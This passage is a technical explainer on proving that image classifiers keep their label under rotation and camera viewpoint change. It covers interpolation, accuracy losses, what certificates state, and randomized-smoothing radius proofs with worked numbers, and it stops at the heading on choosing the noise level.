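# Certified robustness of image classifiers to rotation and change of viewpoint

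## Rotation, viewpoint and why pixel-based guarantees do not cover them

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Research on certified robustness tries to prove that a particular classifier's label for a particular picture will stay the same when the picture changes in some stated way. Most of these proofs cover small changes to the brightness of individual pixels. But real cameras also tilt, shake and photograph objects from the side or from behind, and a classifier that labels an upright, frontal photograph correctly can mislabel any of the resulting pictures. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives traffic signs and airport runways as cases where a regulator would want formal evidence that camera motion cannot change the label.

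### Images, classifiers and the ball of nearby images

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three such grids, so one of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a deterministic function of that list, so the same numbers always give the same label. It is nearly always a neural network, which computes a probability for each label and returns the label with the highest probability.

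A function with that many inputs is vulnerable because an attacker can change every number by an amount too small to notice, each in whichever direction does the most harm, and the effects add up. An adversarial example is an image altered in this way, so that a person sees no difference but the classifier returns a wrong label. Newer systems are still vulnerable. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks that change no pixel value by more than 4/255 (four steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale) on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words.

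The standard guarantee is an answer to this kind of attack. Take an image x and a small number ε, and collect every image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Mathematicians call this collection a ball. The guarantee is a proof that the classifier returns the same label for every image in it. Two ways of measuring distance are common:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The 4/255 above is a distance of this kind.
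- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the change at each pixel, add up the squares and take the root.

### Why a small rotation leaves the ball

Take a greyscale picture of 224 × 224 pixels whose left half is black and whose right half is white, and turn it by 5° about its centre. The vertical edge between the halves now leans. At the top and bottom of the picture it has moved sideways by 112 × tan 5°, or nearly 10 pixels, and between its old and new positions lie two thin triangles with about 1,100 pixels in them. Every pixel in those triangles has gone from black to white or from white to black. (This ignores the corners, which make matters worse.)

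The ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures is therefore 1, the maximum, and about 64 times the 4/255 of the attacks above. Turning the picture by only 1° gives the same distance, because the edge still moves by almost 2 pixels at the top and some pixels still flip completely. Enlarging the ball cannot make the guarantee cover these rotations. A uniform mid-grey square lies within 0.5 of every possible image, so at ε = 0.5 the balls around a cat and a stop sign both contain it, and it cannot have both labels.

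The ℓ2 distance is √1,100, or about 33. The ball of that radius around the original also contains every image made by replacing one 32 × 32 patch with arbitrary content, because each such image is at a distance of at most 32. A patch of that size is as large as a whole photograph in CIFAR-10, one of the field's standard test collections, so it could contain a different object. A proof over this ball would have to show that the label survives all such replacements, which is far more than is needed to certify a 5° tilt.

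A rotation moves an image far in pixel space, even though a single number, the angle, determines the result. As the angle runs from 0° to 5°, the image traces a curve through a space of 50,176 dimensions, one for each pixel, and the curve leaves any ball of useful size around the original almost at once. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) starts from this problem in its work on proofs for rotation, noting that a car turned by 10° is still a car, but the change in pixel values is too large for guarantees built on pixel distance. Durand and colleagues add that a ball large enough to contain the transformed images also contains so many other images that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything.

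Rotation varies only one number, the angle, but angles are continuous, so they cannot all be tested. A test at every tenth of a degree leaves the angles in between unexamined. Li and colleagues rule out such a grid search, in general, for this reason.

### Turning the picture, turning the camera, moving round the object

The word "rotation" covers three operations, which differ in how much one must know about the scene to compute the new image.

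The simplest rotation turns the flat image within its own plane and is described by a single angle. Everything in the new image comes from the original except the corners, which the original does not cover.

When a camera turns about its own centre without changing position, a photograph is still enough to work out the result. Each pixel records the light that arrives along one straight ray through the camera's centre. Turning the camera changes only which pixel catches each ray, so the distance to the objects doesn't matter. If the camera rolls about the axis of its lens, the result is the flat rotation just described. If it swings to the side or tips up or down, shapes stretch towards one edge of the frame, and a strip of the scene that was out of view comes in. Durand and colleagues note that when the camera only turns, the mapping between the two images, called a homography, holds for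 scenes of any shape. Once the camera also changes position, they have to assume that the object in view is flat, like a road sign, and that there is no parallax, the shift of near objects against far ones as the viewpoint moves.

Moving round an object breaks the link with the original photograph. Walk round a mug and the handle comes into sight while the printed logo disappears. No rearrangement of the first photograph's pixels can produce the handle, because the first photograph has no handle in it. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, describe a viewpoint by six numbers, three for the camera's orientation and three for its position, and they needed many photographs of each object, from which they trained a renderer, a model that can draw the object from any chosen viewpoint. (The same work produced ImageNet-V+,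 a test set of views picked to cause errors.)

New views of an object can be generated from a single photograph, but its unseen parts have to be guessed. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, cut the object out of the picture, used a generative model to paint in the background behind it, used a second model to build a plausible three-dimensional shape, and used a third to put the turned object back in the scene. The resulting images are good enough for finding a classifier's mistakes, but they are a poor basis for a proof, since the proof would concern the generated far side of the object and not the real one.

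### How a computer turns a picture

Every proof about rotating a digital image depends on the details of how software computes the rotation. Software uses inverse mapping. For each pixel of the new image, it computes where that point was before the rotation and looks up the brightness there in the old image. If it instead moved each old pixel to its new position, some pixels of the new image would receive two values and others none, because the new positions fall between the points of the grid.

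Put the origin at the centre of the picture, with x running to the right and y upwards, and turn the picture anticlockwise by an angle θ. The pixel at (x, y) in the new image comes from this point in the old one:

x₀ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y₀ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Take θ = 10° and the new pixel at (20, 10). Then x₀ = 20 × 0.9848 + 10 × 0.1736 = 21.43, and y₀ = −20 × 0.1736 + 10 × 0.9848 = 6.38. The old image has no pixel at (21.43, 6.38). It has four around that point, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them in which the nearer ones count for more. The point lies 0.43 of the way from column 21 to column 22 and 0.38 of the way from row 6 to row 7, and these fractions supply the weights. Suppose that the four pixels sit on the border of a bright object:

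| Old pixel | Brightness | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (21, 6) | 0.2 | 0.57 × 0.62 = 0.353 | 0.071 |
| (22, 6) | 0.8 | 0.43 × 0.62 = 0.267 | 0.213 |
| (21, 7) | 0.2 | 0.57 × 0.38 = 0.217 | 0.043 |
| (22, 7) | 1.0 | 0.43 × 0.38 = 0.163 | 0.163 |

The new pixel gets the sum, 0.49, a brightness that none of the four old pixels had. Interpolation has blurred the border slightly. A second rotation would blur it again, so two turns of 5° do not give quite the same image as one turn of 10°.

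As the angle grows from 0° to 10°, the point that supplies our pixel slides along an arc almost 4 pixels long, crossing from one grid square into the next, and the pixel's brightness rises and falls with the parts of the image it passes through. Durand and colleagues trace one such pixel in a picture of a stop sign as the camera swings sideways by up to 10°, and it changes from black to white and then to grey. A proof about rotation has to account for thousands of these changing values at once.

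For pixels near the corners, the computed point can fall outside the old picture. The software has to fill these pixels with something, commonly black. By simple geometry, rotating a square picture leaves about 7% of the new image empty at 10° and 17% at 45°.

*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) studies quarter turns because a rotation of 90°, 180° or 270° only reorders the pixels of a square grid, with no interpolation and nothing missing at the borders. Checking a classifier on quarter turns takes only four runs, so the difficulty lies with the angles in between.

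### How much current models lose

For moderate tilts the average loss is modest. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, measured three widely used networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, first upright and then turned by random angles. The figures here are for the networks before the modification that the paper proposes:

| Network | Upright | Random angle within ±30° | Random angle within ±60° |
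|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| ViT | 81.7% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 75.1% | 70.7% |

The numbers in the table are averages over angles. If a network misclassifies different photographs at different angles, the share it classifies correctly at every angle in the range can be much lower than any of these averages.

Rotations over the full circle reduce accuracy substantially. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) rotated ImageNet pictures by random multiples of 45°. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.0% for a ResNet-50, from 79.4% to 58.8% for a ViT, and from 77.1% to 67.0% for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The corners lost in rotation explain little of this drop. When the researchers turned the pictures back by the correct angle, with the corners still missing,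 accuracy returned to within about 2.5 points of the upright figure. They attribute the drop partly to the training data, since people mostly photograph things the right way up.

Large vision-language models detect rotation more accurately on familiar material. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two pictures and asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other. GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs rotated by quarter and half turns. On letters and characters from various scripts, rotated by 10° to 90°, it was right between 68% and 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The high score on photographs therefore probably comes more from recognising the object than from tracking the rotation.

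Rotation also lowers accuracy on questions about how objects relate to each other. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that a quarter turn reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 89.8% to 58.8% on one test set, but only from 80.2% to 78.5% on another. Some of the larger drop may not reflect real errors, because a quarter turn can change "left of" to "above" while the answer key stays the same.

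Changes of viewpoint are harder still. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clinical test of spatial memory: the model is shown a computer-generated landscape and then has to pick the same place out of four candidates, with colours and lighting changed. GPT-5.6 Luna answered every question correctly when the camera did not move, but its accuracy fell to 31% when the camera moved round by 45° or more, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 65% to 39%, and a human observer from 100% to 82%. The test has only 100 questions, and the wrong candidates were deliberately similar to the right one. With more distinct alternatives, the two models reached 55% and 85% respectively on the moved views, so they retain some of the layout, but only coarsely.

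To test labels rather than places, as that test did, Singhal and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of everyday objects from many sides and ranked each object's views from easiest to hardest. On the hardest views, a version of CLIP adapted to pictures without backgrounds was right 12% of the time. The ranking used the probability given to the correct label, so low accuracy on the hardest views is partly a result of the method. The figure also doesn't estimate how often a camera would encounter such views, but a guarantee over all viewpoints would have to hold for them.

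## What a robustness certificate states

Take a classifier F, an image x and a set S of transformation parameters, for example all angles from −5° to 5°. Write T_θ(x) for the image that the software produces when it turns x by the angle θ. A robustness certificate is a proof of this statement:

for every θ in S, F(T_θ(x)) = F(x)

A certificate for rotations between −5° and 5° covers every angle in that range, including angles nobody has tested, but it doesn't cover 5.1°. It applies to only one trained classifier and one image. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign therefore doesn't cover any other photograph of the sign, and it no longer applies once the network is retrained. It also doesn't cover an image that is both rotated and slightly darker, unless S includes a parameter for brightness.

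The transformation T is also part of the statement. It includes the interpolation rule and the colour that fills the empty corners, so a proof for black corners does not carry over to grey ones. Software rotation interpolates between the pixels of an existing image, whereas a tilted camera samples the scene directly on its own pixel grid and captures real scenery in the corners. A certificate for software rotation is useful for tilted cameras only if the two kinds of image are close enough.

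Durand and colleagues call the set of images T_θ(x) for all θ in S the attack space. A certificate is then a proof that every image in the attack space gets the same label. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) sets the slightly stronger condition that the correct label must score higher than every other label at every angle in the interval. Its tool, Super-DeepG, is meant for networks that detect runways.

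### Wrong labels, constant classifiers and the digit 6

The formula above does not include the true label, and definitions in the field differ on whether the label must be correct. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the label stay the same. A stop sign that a network labels "speed limit" at every angle from −5° to 5° therefore has a valid certificate. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, compares each label with the true one, so the same stop sign would fail. A common solution is to leave correctness out of the certificate and check it when counting certified images. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) counts an image only if it passes the paper's robustness test and the network labels the untransformed image correctly.

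That second condition is needed because a program that always returns "cat" has a certificate for every image, angle and viewpoint. On ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time.

A certificate that covers a wide range of angles can prove that a classifier is wrong. Most people read a handwritten 6 as a 9 when it is rotated by 180°. This rotation needs no interpolation, so the result can match, pixel for pixel, an image of a digit that someone wrote as a 9. If the classifier labels the upright 6 correctly and has a certificate for all angles up to 180°, it must label that 9 as a 6.

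Certificates for a 6 and a 9 can conflict at angles well below 180°. The 6 turned by 90° is the same image as the 9 turned by 90° the other way, and a classifier gives that image only one label. A classifier that labels both digits correctly therefore cannot have certificates up to 90° in both directions for each of them. In general, the two ranges must add up to less than 180°, so a range of 120° for the 6 leaves less than 60° for the 9. Pautov and colleagues stay within this limit on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, where they use angles up to 50° either way. Road signs can have tighter limits. A quarter turn changes an arrow pointing straight ahead into an arrow pointing left, so those two ranges must add up to less than 90°. Someone therefore has to decide over which angles the label should stay the same before trying to prove a certificate.

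### The network inside and the classifier around it

Two papers can both report that an image is certified for ±10° but have proved different things, for example because they certify different classifiers. Some methods certify the base classifier, which is the ordinary network. Randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier built around that network, which rotates the input by many random angles and returns the most common label. The certificate doesn't cover the base network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network many times for each prediction. In Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, one prediction on an ImageNet photograph used 1,000 random rotations and took 5.43 seconds. But smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with large networks. In the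 comparison by Li, Xie and Li, which concerns pixel noise, only smoothing had reached networks of ImageNet size.

Smoothing also introduces chance, because the winning label's true share of the votes has to be estimated from a sample of random rotations. According to the survey, if some change within the range alters the label, a deterministic method will never issue a certificate, while a probabilistic method may issue a false one with probability at most α, a small number chosen in advance.

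Fischer and colleagues set α, the risk that random sampling produces a false certificate, at 1%. A true certificate covers all the angles, so α is not the share of angles at which the label may change. If a method with this α processes 1,000 images that should not be certified, it will certify at most 10 of them on average. Cohen and colleagues rule out smoothing for their runway work because they require deterministic proofs.

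### Every angle, or nearly every angle

Pautov and colleagues weaken the words "for every" themselves. Their method, CC-Cert, takes an ordinary network and puts an upper limit on the share of angles at which the label changes, when the angle is drawn at random from the range. It works like this:

1. Run the network on the original image and halve the gap between the two highest probabilities. If they are 0.80 and 0.10, half the gap is d = 0.35.
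2. Turn the image by a random angle, run the network again, and let Z be the largest change in the probability of any label. If Z is below 0.35, the leading label still has more than 0.45 and every other label has less than 0.45, so the label is the same.
3. The share of angles that change the label is therefore at most the probability that Z reaches d. By the Chernoff–Cramér inequality, this probability is at most the average of e^(tZ) divided by e^(td), for any positive number t.
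4. Estimate that average from 200 random rotations and use the t that gives the lowest limit. Do this 30 times, keep the highest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

The method was tested on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labelled 91.2% of upright pictures correctly. For rotations of up to 10° either way, 64.6% of 500 test images had the right label and a limit below one in ten billion. With a limit of one in ten thousand, the figure was 71.0%. The network labelled 73.4% of the images correctly at all 20 angles of a test grid.

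A limit of one in ten billion is surprisingly low to get from 6,000 rotations. Pautov and colleagues note that counting failures would take at least 10,000 rotations to establish a limit of one in ten thousand. CC-Cert gets a lower limit from fewer rotations because it uses the size of each change in the probabilities, but it also assumes that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean. If so, the chance that the computed limit is too low is less than (1/3)^30, but if the standard deviation is ten times the mean, the same formula gives 55%.

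A narrow band of bad angles would produce such a large spread. If the label changes at one angle in ten thousand and the network's output barely moves at the others, there is a better than even chance that all 6,000 rotations miss the band and the computed limit is close to zero. Two published results are consistent with this problem. When scale and brightness changed together, 10.4% of CIFAR-10 images met the strictest limit, but the network was right at every tested setting for only 10.2%. The MNIST results show a similar discrepancy. Neither would be possible if the limit were proved for every parameter and both figures came from the same images.

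Even a correct limit of one in ten thousand leaves up to 0.002° of a 20° range unprotected. Random camera shake will almost never produce an angle in that gap, but an attacker who chooses the angle could. Pautov and colleagues leave the worst case as an open question. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) still uses their method to certify networks.

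### When a method finds no proof

A method is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if every failure to certify means that an error exists. Most deterministic methods for rotation are sound but incomplete because they check a larger set of images than the set of rotated images. Cohen and colleagues cannot compute the exact set of rotated images, so they enclose the brightness of each pixel between two straight lines that hold over the whole interval of angles. The enclosed set contains every rotated image, along with many that no rotation produces. If the network labels the whole enclosed set correctly, the certificate is true. If it mislabels an image in the set, that image may be one that no rotation produces.

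A method can fail to certify a classifier even when rotation never changes the label. Suppose a picture has two pixels. As the angle grows, one pixel brightens from 0 to 1 while the other darkens from 1 to 0, so they always add up to 1. The classifier returns "sign" whenever the sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the label never changes. But a method that records only that each pixel lies between 0 and 1 also has to allow for both pixels being 1. The sum would then be 2 and the label would be different, so the method cannot issue a certificate.

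For pixel noise, Li, Xie and Li report that one of the tighter approximate methods certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete methods did. However, complete methods require a lot of computation because the problem is NP-complete, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) still gives this as the reason for using approximations.

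Completeness also depends on the set of images being verified. Durand and colleagues use VENUS, a verifier that is complete for the pixel bounds they give it. But those bounds include images that the moving camera could never take, and VENUS may find a classification error on one of them, so the procedure as a whole is incomplete.

Showing that a rotation fools a classifier requires finding an angle at which the label changes, which one run of the network can confirm. An image can therefore have a certificate, a known angle that changes its label, or neither, and many images have neither.

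A verifier that is sound on paper can also be unsound when it runs on a computer, because computers round numbers. Li, Xie and Li cite two groups of researchers who found that rounding made some complete verifiers unsound, and that an adversary could exploit this to fool the verifiers.

### From the received image back to the original

So far x has been a clean image from a test set. A deployed system receives an image x′ that may already have been rotated, and it does not have the original. Fischer and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for this case. An individual guarantee is a certificate computed for x′ itself, proving that x′ has the same label as the original. A distributional guarantee is a score computed beforehand on clean test images, and it should hold on average for new images of the same kind.

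With added pixel noise, an ordinary certificate provides both. The argument for the individual guarantee is short:

1. The attacker adds noise δ, smaller than r, to the original x. The system receives x′ = x + δ.
2. The system proves that the label is the same for every image within distance r of x′.
3. The original is x′ − δ, and its distance from x′ is the size of δ, which is less than r.
4. The original is therefore one of the images covered by the proof, so x and x′ have the same label.

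Suppose the attacker instead rotates x by 10° to get x′, and the system proves that the label of x′ stays the same under every further rotation of up to 10° in either direction. The argument works only if the proof covers x. The only candidate is x′ rotated back by 10°, but that image differs from x because interpolation has blurred it twice and the content that left the frame at the corners is lost.

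Shifting an image and then shifting it back can blur it. For example, take a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting the row half a pixel to the right makes each new pixel the average of two old ones, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so the bright pixel is now spread over three. A proof about this blurred row does not cover the original.

If a certificate computed from the clean image x covers ±10°, the classifier gives every version of x turned by up to 10° the same label as x. But a system that receives only the turned image x′ cannot compute this certificate, so it has to rely on the average over a test set. Fischer and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Balunović and colleagues that certified 87.01% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30° either way. If new digits resemble the test set, one can expect about the same share of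 them to be safe, without knowing which ones.

According to Fischer and colleagues, the other methods for rotation up to 2020 gave only distributional guarantees, including the deterministic methods and the smoothing work that became *TSS*. Super-DeepG, the homography method of Durand and colleagues and CC-Cert belong in the same group, since all three start their calculations from the untransformed image. Fischer and colleagues offer two methods for obtaining an individual guarantee. IndivSPT works backwards from the received image to a set containing every original that could have produced it, and bounds the interpolation error over that set. DistSPT estimates an error bound in advance from training images, so its individual guarantee holds only for the share of images whose error is within that bound.

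| Method | Classifier | Kind of proof | Angles or poses covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndivSPT | smoothed | stated confidence | all in the range | individual |
| DistSPT, bound from training images | smoothed | stated confidence | all in the range | individual, for a stated share of images |
| *TSS*, early version | smoothed | stated confidence | all in the range | distributional |
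| CC-Cert | base | stated confidence, under an assumption | all but a small share | distributional |
| Super-DeepG | base | deterministic | all in the range | distributional |
| Durand and colleagues | base | deterministic | all in the range | distributional |

To test IndivSPT, Fischer and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by up to 10° either way, using whichever of 100 random angles was worst for the base network. The smoothed classifier labelled 82% of the attacked images correctly, and for 81% it could certify that the label matched that of the unseen original. The smoothing took about 25 seconds per image. DistSPT gave the same guarantee for 91 of 100 digits rotated by up to 30°, and those 91 labels were also correct. Both guarantees hold only if the attacker stayed within the stated range, and the system may have no way of detecting a larger rotation.

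### Certification by a regulator

In aviation, "certification" is a legal act. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, the European Union's basic law on civil aviation safety, defines it as a form of recognition, based on an appropriate assessment, that a product, part, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. A certificate is the document that attests this. The law requires a type certificate for the design of an aircraft and certification for later changes to that design.

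A computer program issues a robustness certificate for one image and one range of parameters. The certificate may serve as evidence in an application for a type certificate, as Durand and colleagues present their method, but robustness is a small part of what a regulator examines. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also asks for evidence about the training data, the intended function and its limits, the role of the human operator, and monitoring after deployment.

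Aviation regulators have not yet settled how much weight a proof about rotation would carry. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for developers, but that no regulatory guidelines yet prescribe the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026 it released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, open for comment until August 12. Fischer and colleagues warned in 2020 that regulators need to understand precisely which property a method certifies, or they may approve a safety-critical system based on a misconception.

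## Certified radius, derived from votes over random angles

Randomized smoothing obtains its certificates by counting a classifier's votes over randomly rotated copies of an image. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small extra rotation cannot change the winner. The certified radius is the largest extra rotation for which this is provable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved this kind of guarantee for random noise added to pixels, and Fischer and colleagues extended it to angles.

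### The theorem

Write f for the base classifier and, as before, T_β(x) for the picture x turned by β. Draw β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, measured in degrees. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(T_β(x)) = c)

Let p_A be the probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ(1.28) = 0.90 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. The theorem states that g gives T_γ(x) the same label as x for every angle γ smaller in size than

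R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The runner-up's share is at most 1 − p_A, because the shares add up to 1. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives a simpler and sometimes smaller radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 30°, a label that wins 90% of the votes has a radius of 30° × 1.28, or about 38°. At 60% the radius is about 8°, and at 50% it is zero.

The theorem requires that turning a picture by γ and then by β give the same result as turning it once by γ + β. Digital pictures satisfy this only approximately, because of interpolation error. Fischer and colleagues allow for the error by subtracting a small probability ρ from p_A and adding it to p_B. With ρ = 0.001, the value they aim for, the 38° radius shrinks by about 0.2°, though keeping ρ that small has drawbacks.

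### Proof for a single angle

For a single picture of a stop sign, every possible angle can be placed on a line and marked with the label that f gives the picture at that angle. The share p_A is the area under a bell curve, centred at 0°, over the angles marked "stop sign". If someone turns the picture by γ, the random rotations centre on γ instead, so the bell curve slides along the line while the marks stay in place. The proof bounds the share of votes that "stop sign" can lose as a result.

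1. At the angle θ, the height of the moved curve divided by the height of the original curve is exp((γθ − γ²/2)/σ²). For positive γ this ratio grows with θ, so the slide takes weight from angles on the left and gives it to angles on the right.
2. The stop sign therefore loses most if all its angles lie as far left as possible. To have the share p_A, they must then fill the line up to a cut at σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
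3. No other arrangement with the same share loses more. To get to any other arrangement, one removes some angles left of the cut and adds angles right of it that have the same weight under the original curve. The ratio is higher on the right, so under the moved curve the added angles weigh at least as much as the removed ones.
4. In this worst case the stop sign keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − γ/σ).
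5. By the mirror image of the argument, the runner-up gains most if its angles lie as far right as possible, and its share then rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + γ/σ).
6. The stop sign still wins if the share in step 4 exceeds the share in step 5. That holds when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − γ/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + γ/σ, which rearranges to γ < R. Negative angles give the same limit.

Step 3 is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests. Li and colleagues use the lemma to prove a theorem for any distribution of random parameters.

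The formula can't be improved using the vote shares alone, because a classifier can exist that matches the worst case. With σ = 30° and p_A = 0.9, that classifier returns "stop sign" at every angle up to 38.4° and a different label at larger angles. Turning the picture by 20° reduces the vote share for "stop sign" to 73%, and turning it by 38.4° reduces it to exactly half.

Real networks' errors are usually less one-sided, which makes the certified radius smaller than the true one. Suppose a network is right whenever the sign is within 60° of upright in either direction, and wrong otherwise. With σ = 30°, the correct label gets 95.4% of the votes for an upright sign and the theorem gives a radius of 51°, but the smoothed label changes only at about 60°. The theorem gives a smaller radius because it covers the worst case, in which all the errors are on the side towards which the picture turns,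 while this network's errors are split equally between the two sides.

Equivalently, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by at most 1/σ per degree as the picture turns. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) starts from bounds like this on the rate of change and extends them to transformations whose parameters combine in more complicated ways. When the parameters simply add, it recovers the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In harder cases it estimates the bound numerically from random samples, so those certificates depend on an approximation that the proof above does not need.

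### Uniform noise

The random angle can also come from a uniform distribution, in which every angle between −λ and λ is equally likely. The proof is then much shorter. Turning the picture by γ slides a window of width 2λ, so a fraction γ/2λ of the old angles drops out at one end and the same fraction of new angles comes in at the other. In the worst case, every angle that drops out was a vote for the winner and every new one is a vote for the runner-up. The winner survives if p_A − γ/2λ is still greater than p_B + γ/2λ, so

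R = λ · (p_A − p_B)

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) uses this version for rotation because angles are bounded. The formulas that Li and colleagues derive can be used to compare several distributions. The radii below are all calculated for noise with a standard deviation of 30° (for uniform noise, λ = 52°) and with p_B = 1 − p_A. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution.

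| Winner's share p_A | Normal | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.6° | 10.4° | 4.7° |
| 0.90 | 38.4° | 41.6° | 34.1° |
| 0.99 | 69.8° | 50.9° | 83.0° |

Uniform noise gives a larger radius than normal noise until the winning class has about 93% of the votes. Above that share it gives a smaller one, because its radius cannot exceed λ. This comparison assumes that the winning class gets the same share of votes under all three kinds of noise, which may not hold for a real network because heavier tails produce more extreme rotations.

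Alfarra and colleagues tried values of λ from 18° to 180°. At 180° the window covers the full circle, so if we ignore interpolation and lost corners, rotating the picture changes neither the votes nor the label. The formula still gives a radius of only 180° × (p_A − p_B). The drawback is that a handwritten 6 always gets the same label as a 9 that is the same shape upside down.

### Estimating the share from a finite number of votes

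The procedure of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for estimating p_A, applied to angles, is:

1. Draw a small number of random angles, for example 100, and note which label gets the most votes.
2. Draw a larger number n of new angles and count the votes k for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on the label's true share that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the lower bound is above ½, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

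The second step needs new angles because a label may have won the first batch by chance, and reusing those votes would then overstate its share.

The usual lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the share p at which a result of k or more votes out of n would have a probability of exactly α:

α = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. If the true share were below p, getting this many votes would be even less likely. The bound is still a standard tool, and *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) builds its guarantee on it.

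Suppose 929 of 1,000 rotated copies get the label "stop sign" and α is 0.001. The lower bound is then 0.900, and with σ = 30° the radius is 38°. Using the raw share of 0.929 would give 44°, but would not account for the chance that the sample overstates the true share. With 92,900 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound rises to about 0.926 and the radius to 43.5°.

At the same α, a label needs at least 550 of 1,000 votes for a certificate. With 549 votes, the procedure abstains, although the label has a clear majority in the sample.

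A prediction without a radius takes fewer votes, because the system only has to establish which of the two leading labels is ahead. Suppose 60 of 100 votes go to "stop sign" and 25 to the runner-up. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 trials, so the system can return "stop sign". The same votes would not support a certificate, because they do not show at α = 0.001 that the true share for "stop sign" is above half. With pixel noise on ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found that prediction abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

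An attacker can cause abstention even inside the certified radius. For the worst-case classifier with p_A = 0.9, a turn of 38° leaves the stop sign with 50.6% of the votes. It is still the correct output of g, but 1,000 votes will rarely be enough to confirm it. As one remedy, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a margin. Step 4 of the proof guarantees that the stop sign keeps at least 60% of the votes for turns of up to σ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)), or about 31°.

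### The ceiling set by the number of votes

Even a perfect network gets a limited radius, because a finite sample cannot prove that a share is 100%. If all n votes agree, the sum in the Clopper–Pearson formula has only one term, pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), so no image can have a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 the ceilings are:

| Votes | Highest possible lower bound | Highest possible radius | With σ = 30° |
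|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 45° |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 74° |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 96° |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 114° |

Each tenfold increase in computation raises the ceiling on the certified radius by less than the one before. Accepting more risk by raising α also helps little. With 1,000 votes, increasing α from 0.1% to 1% lifts the ceiling only from 2.46σ to 2.6σ.

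The ceiling matters most for methods that can sample only a few rotations. Fischer and colleagues evaluated thousands of extra noisy copies for each rotation to deal with interpolation error, so in many experiments they used only 50 angles. With 50 angles, their σ of 30° and the risk they allot to this step, no image could get a radius of 38° or more. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 200 angles raised the share of images classified correctly with a radius of at least 30° from 19% to 25%, while the time per image rose from 90 to 351 seconds.

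Uniform noise loses little to sampling. With 1,000 unanimous votes, its radius is already 98.6% of λ, the most it could ever be.

### Choosing σ

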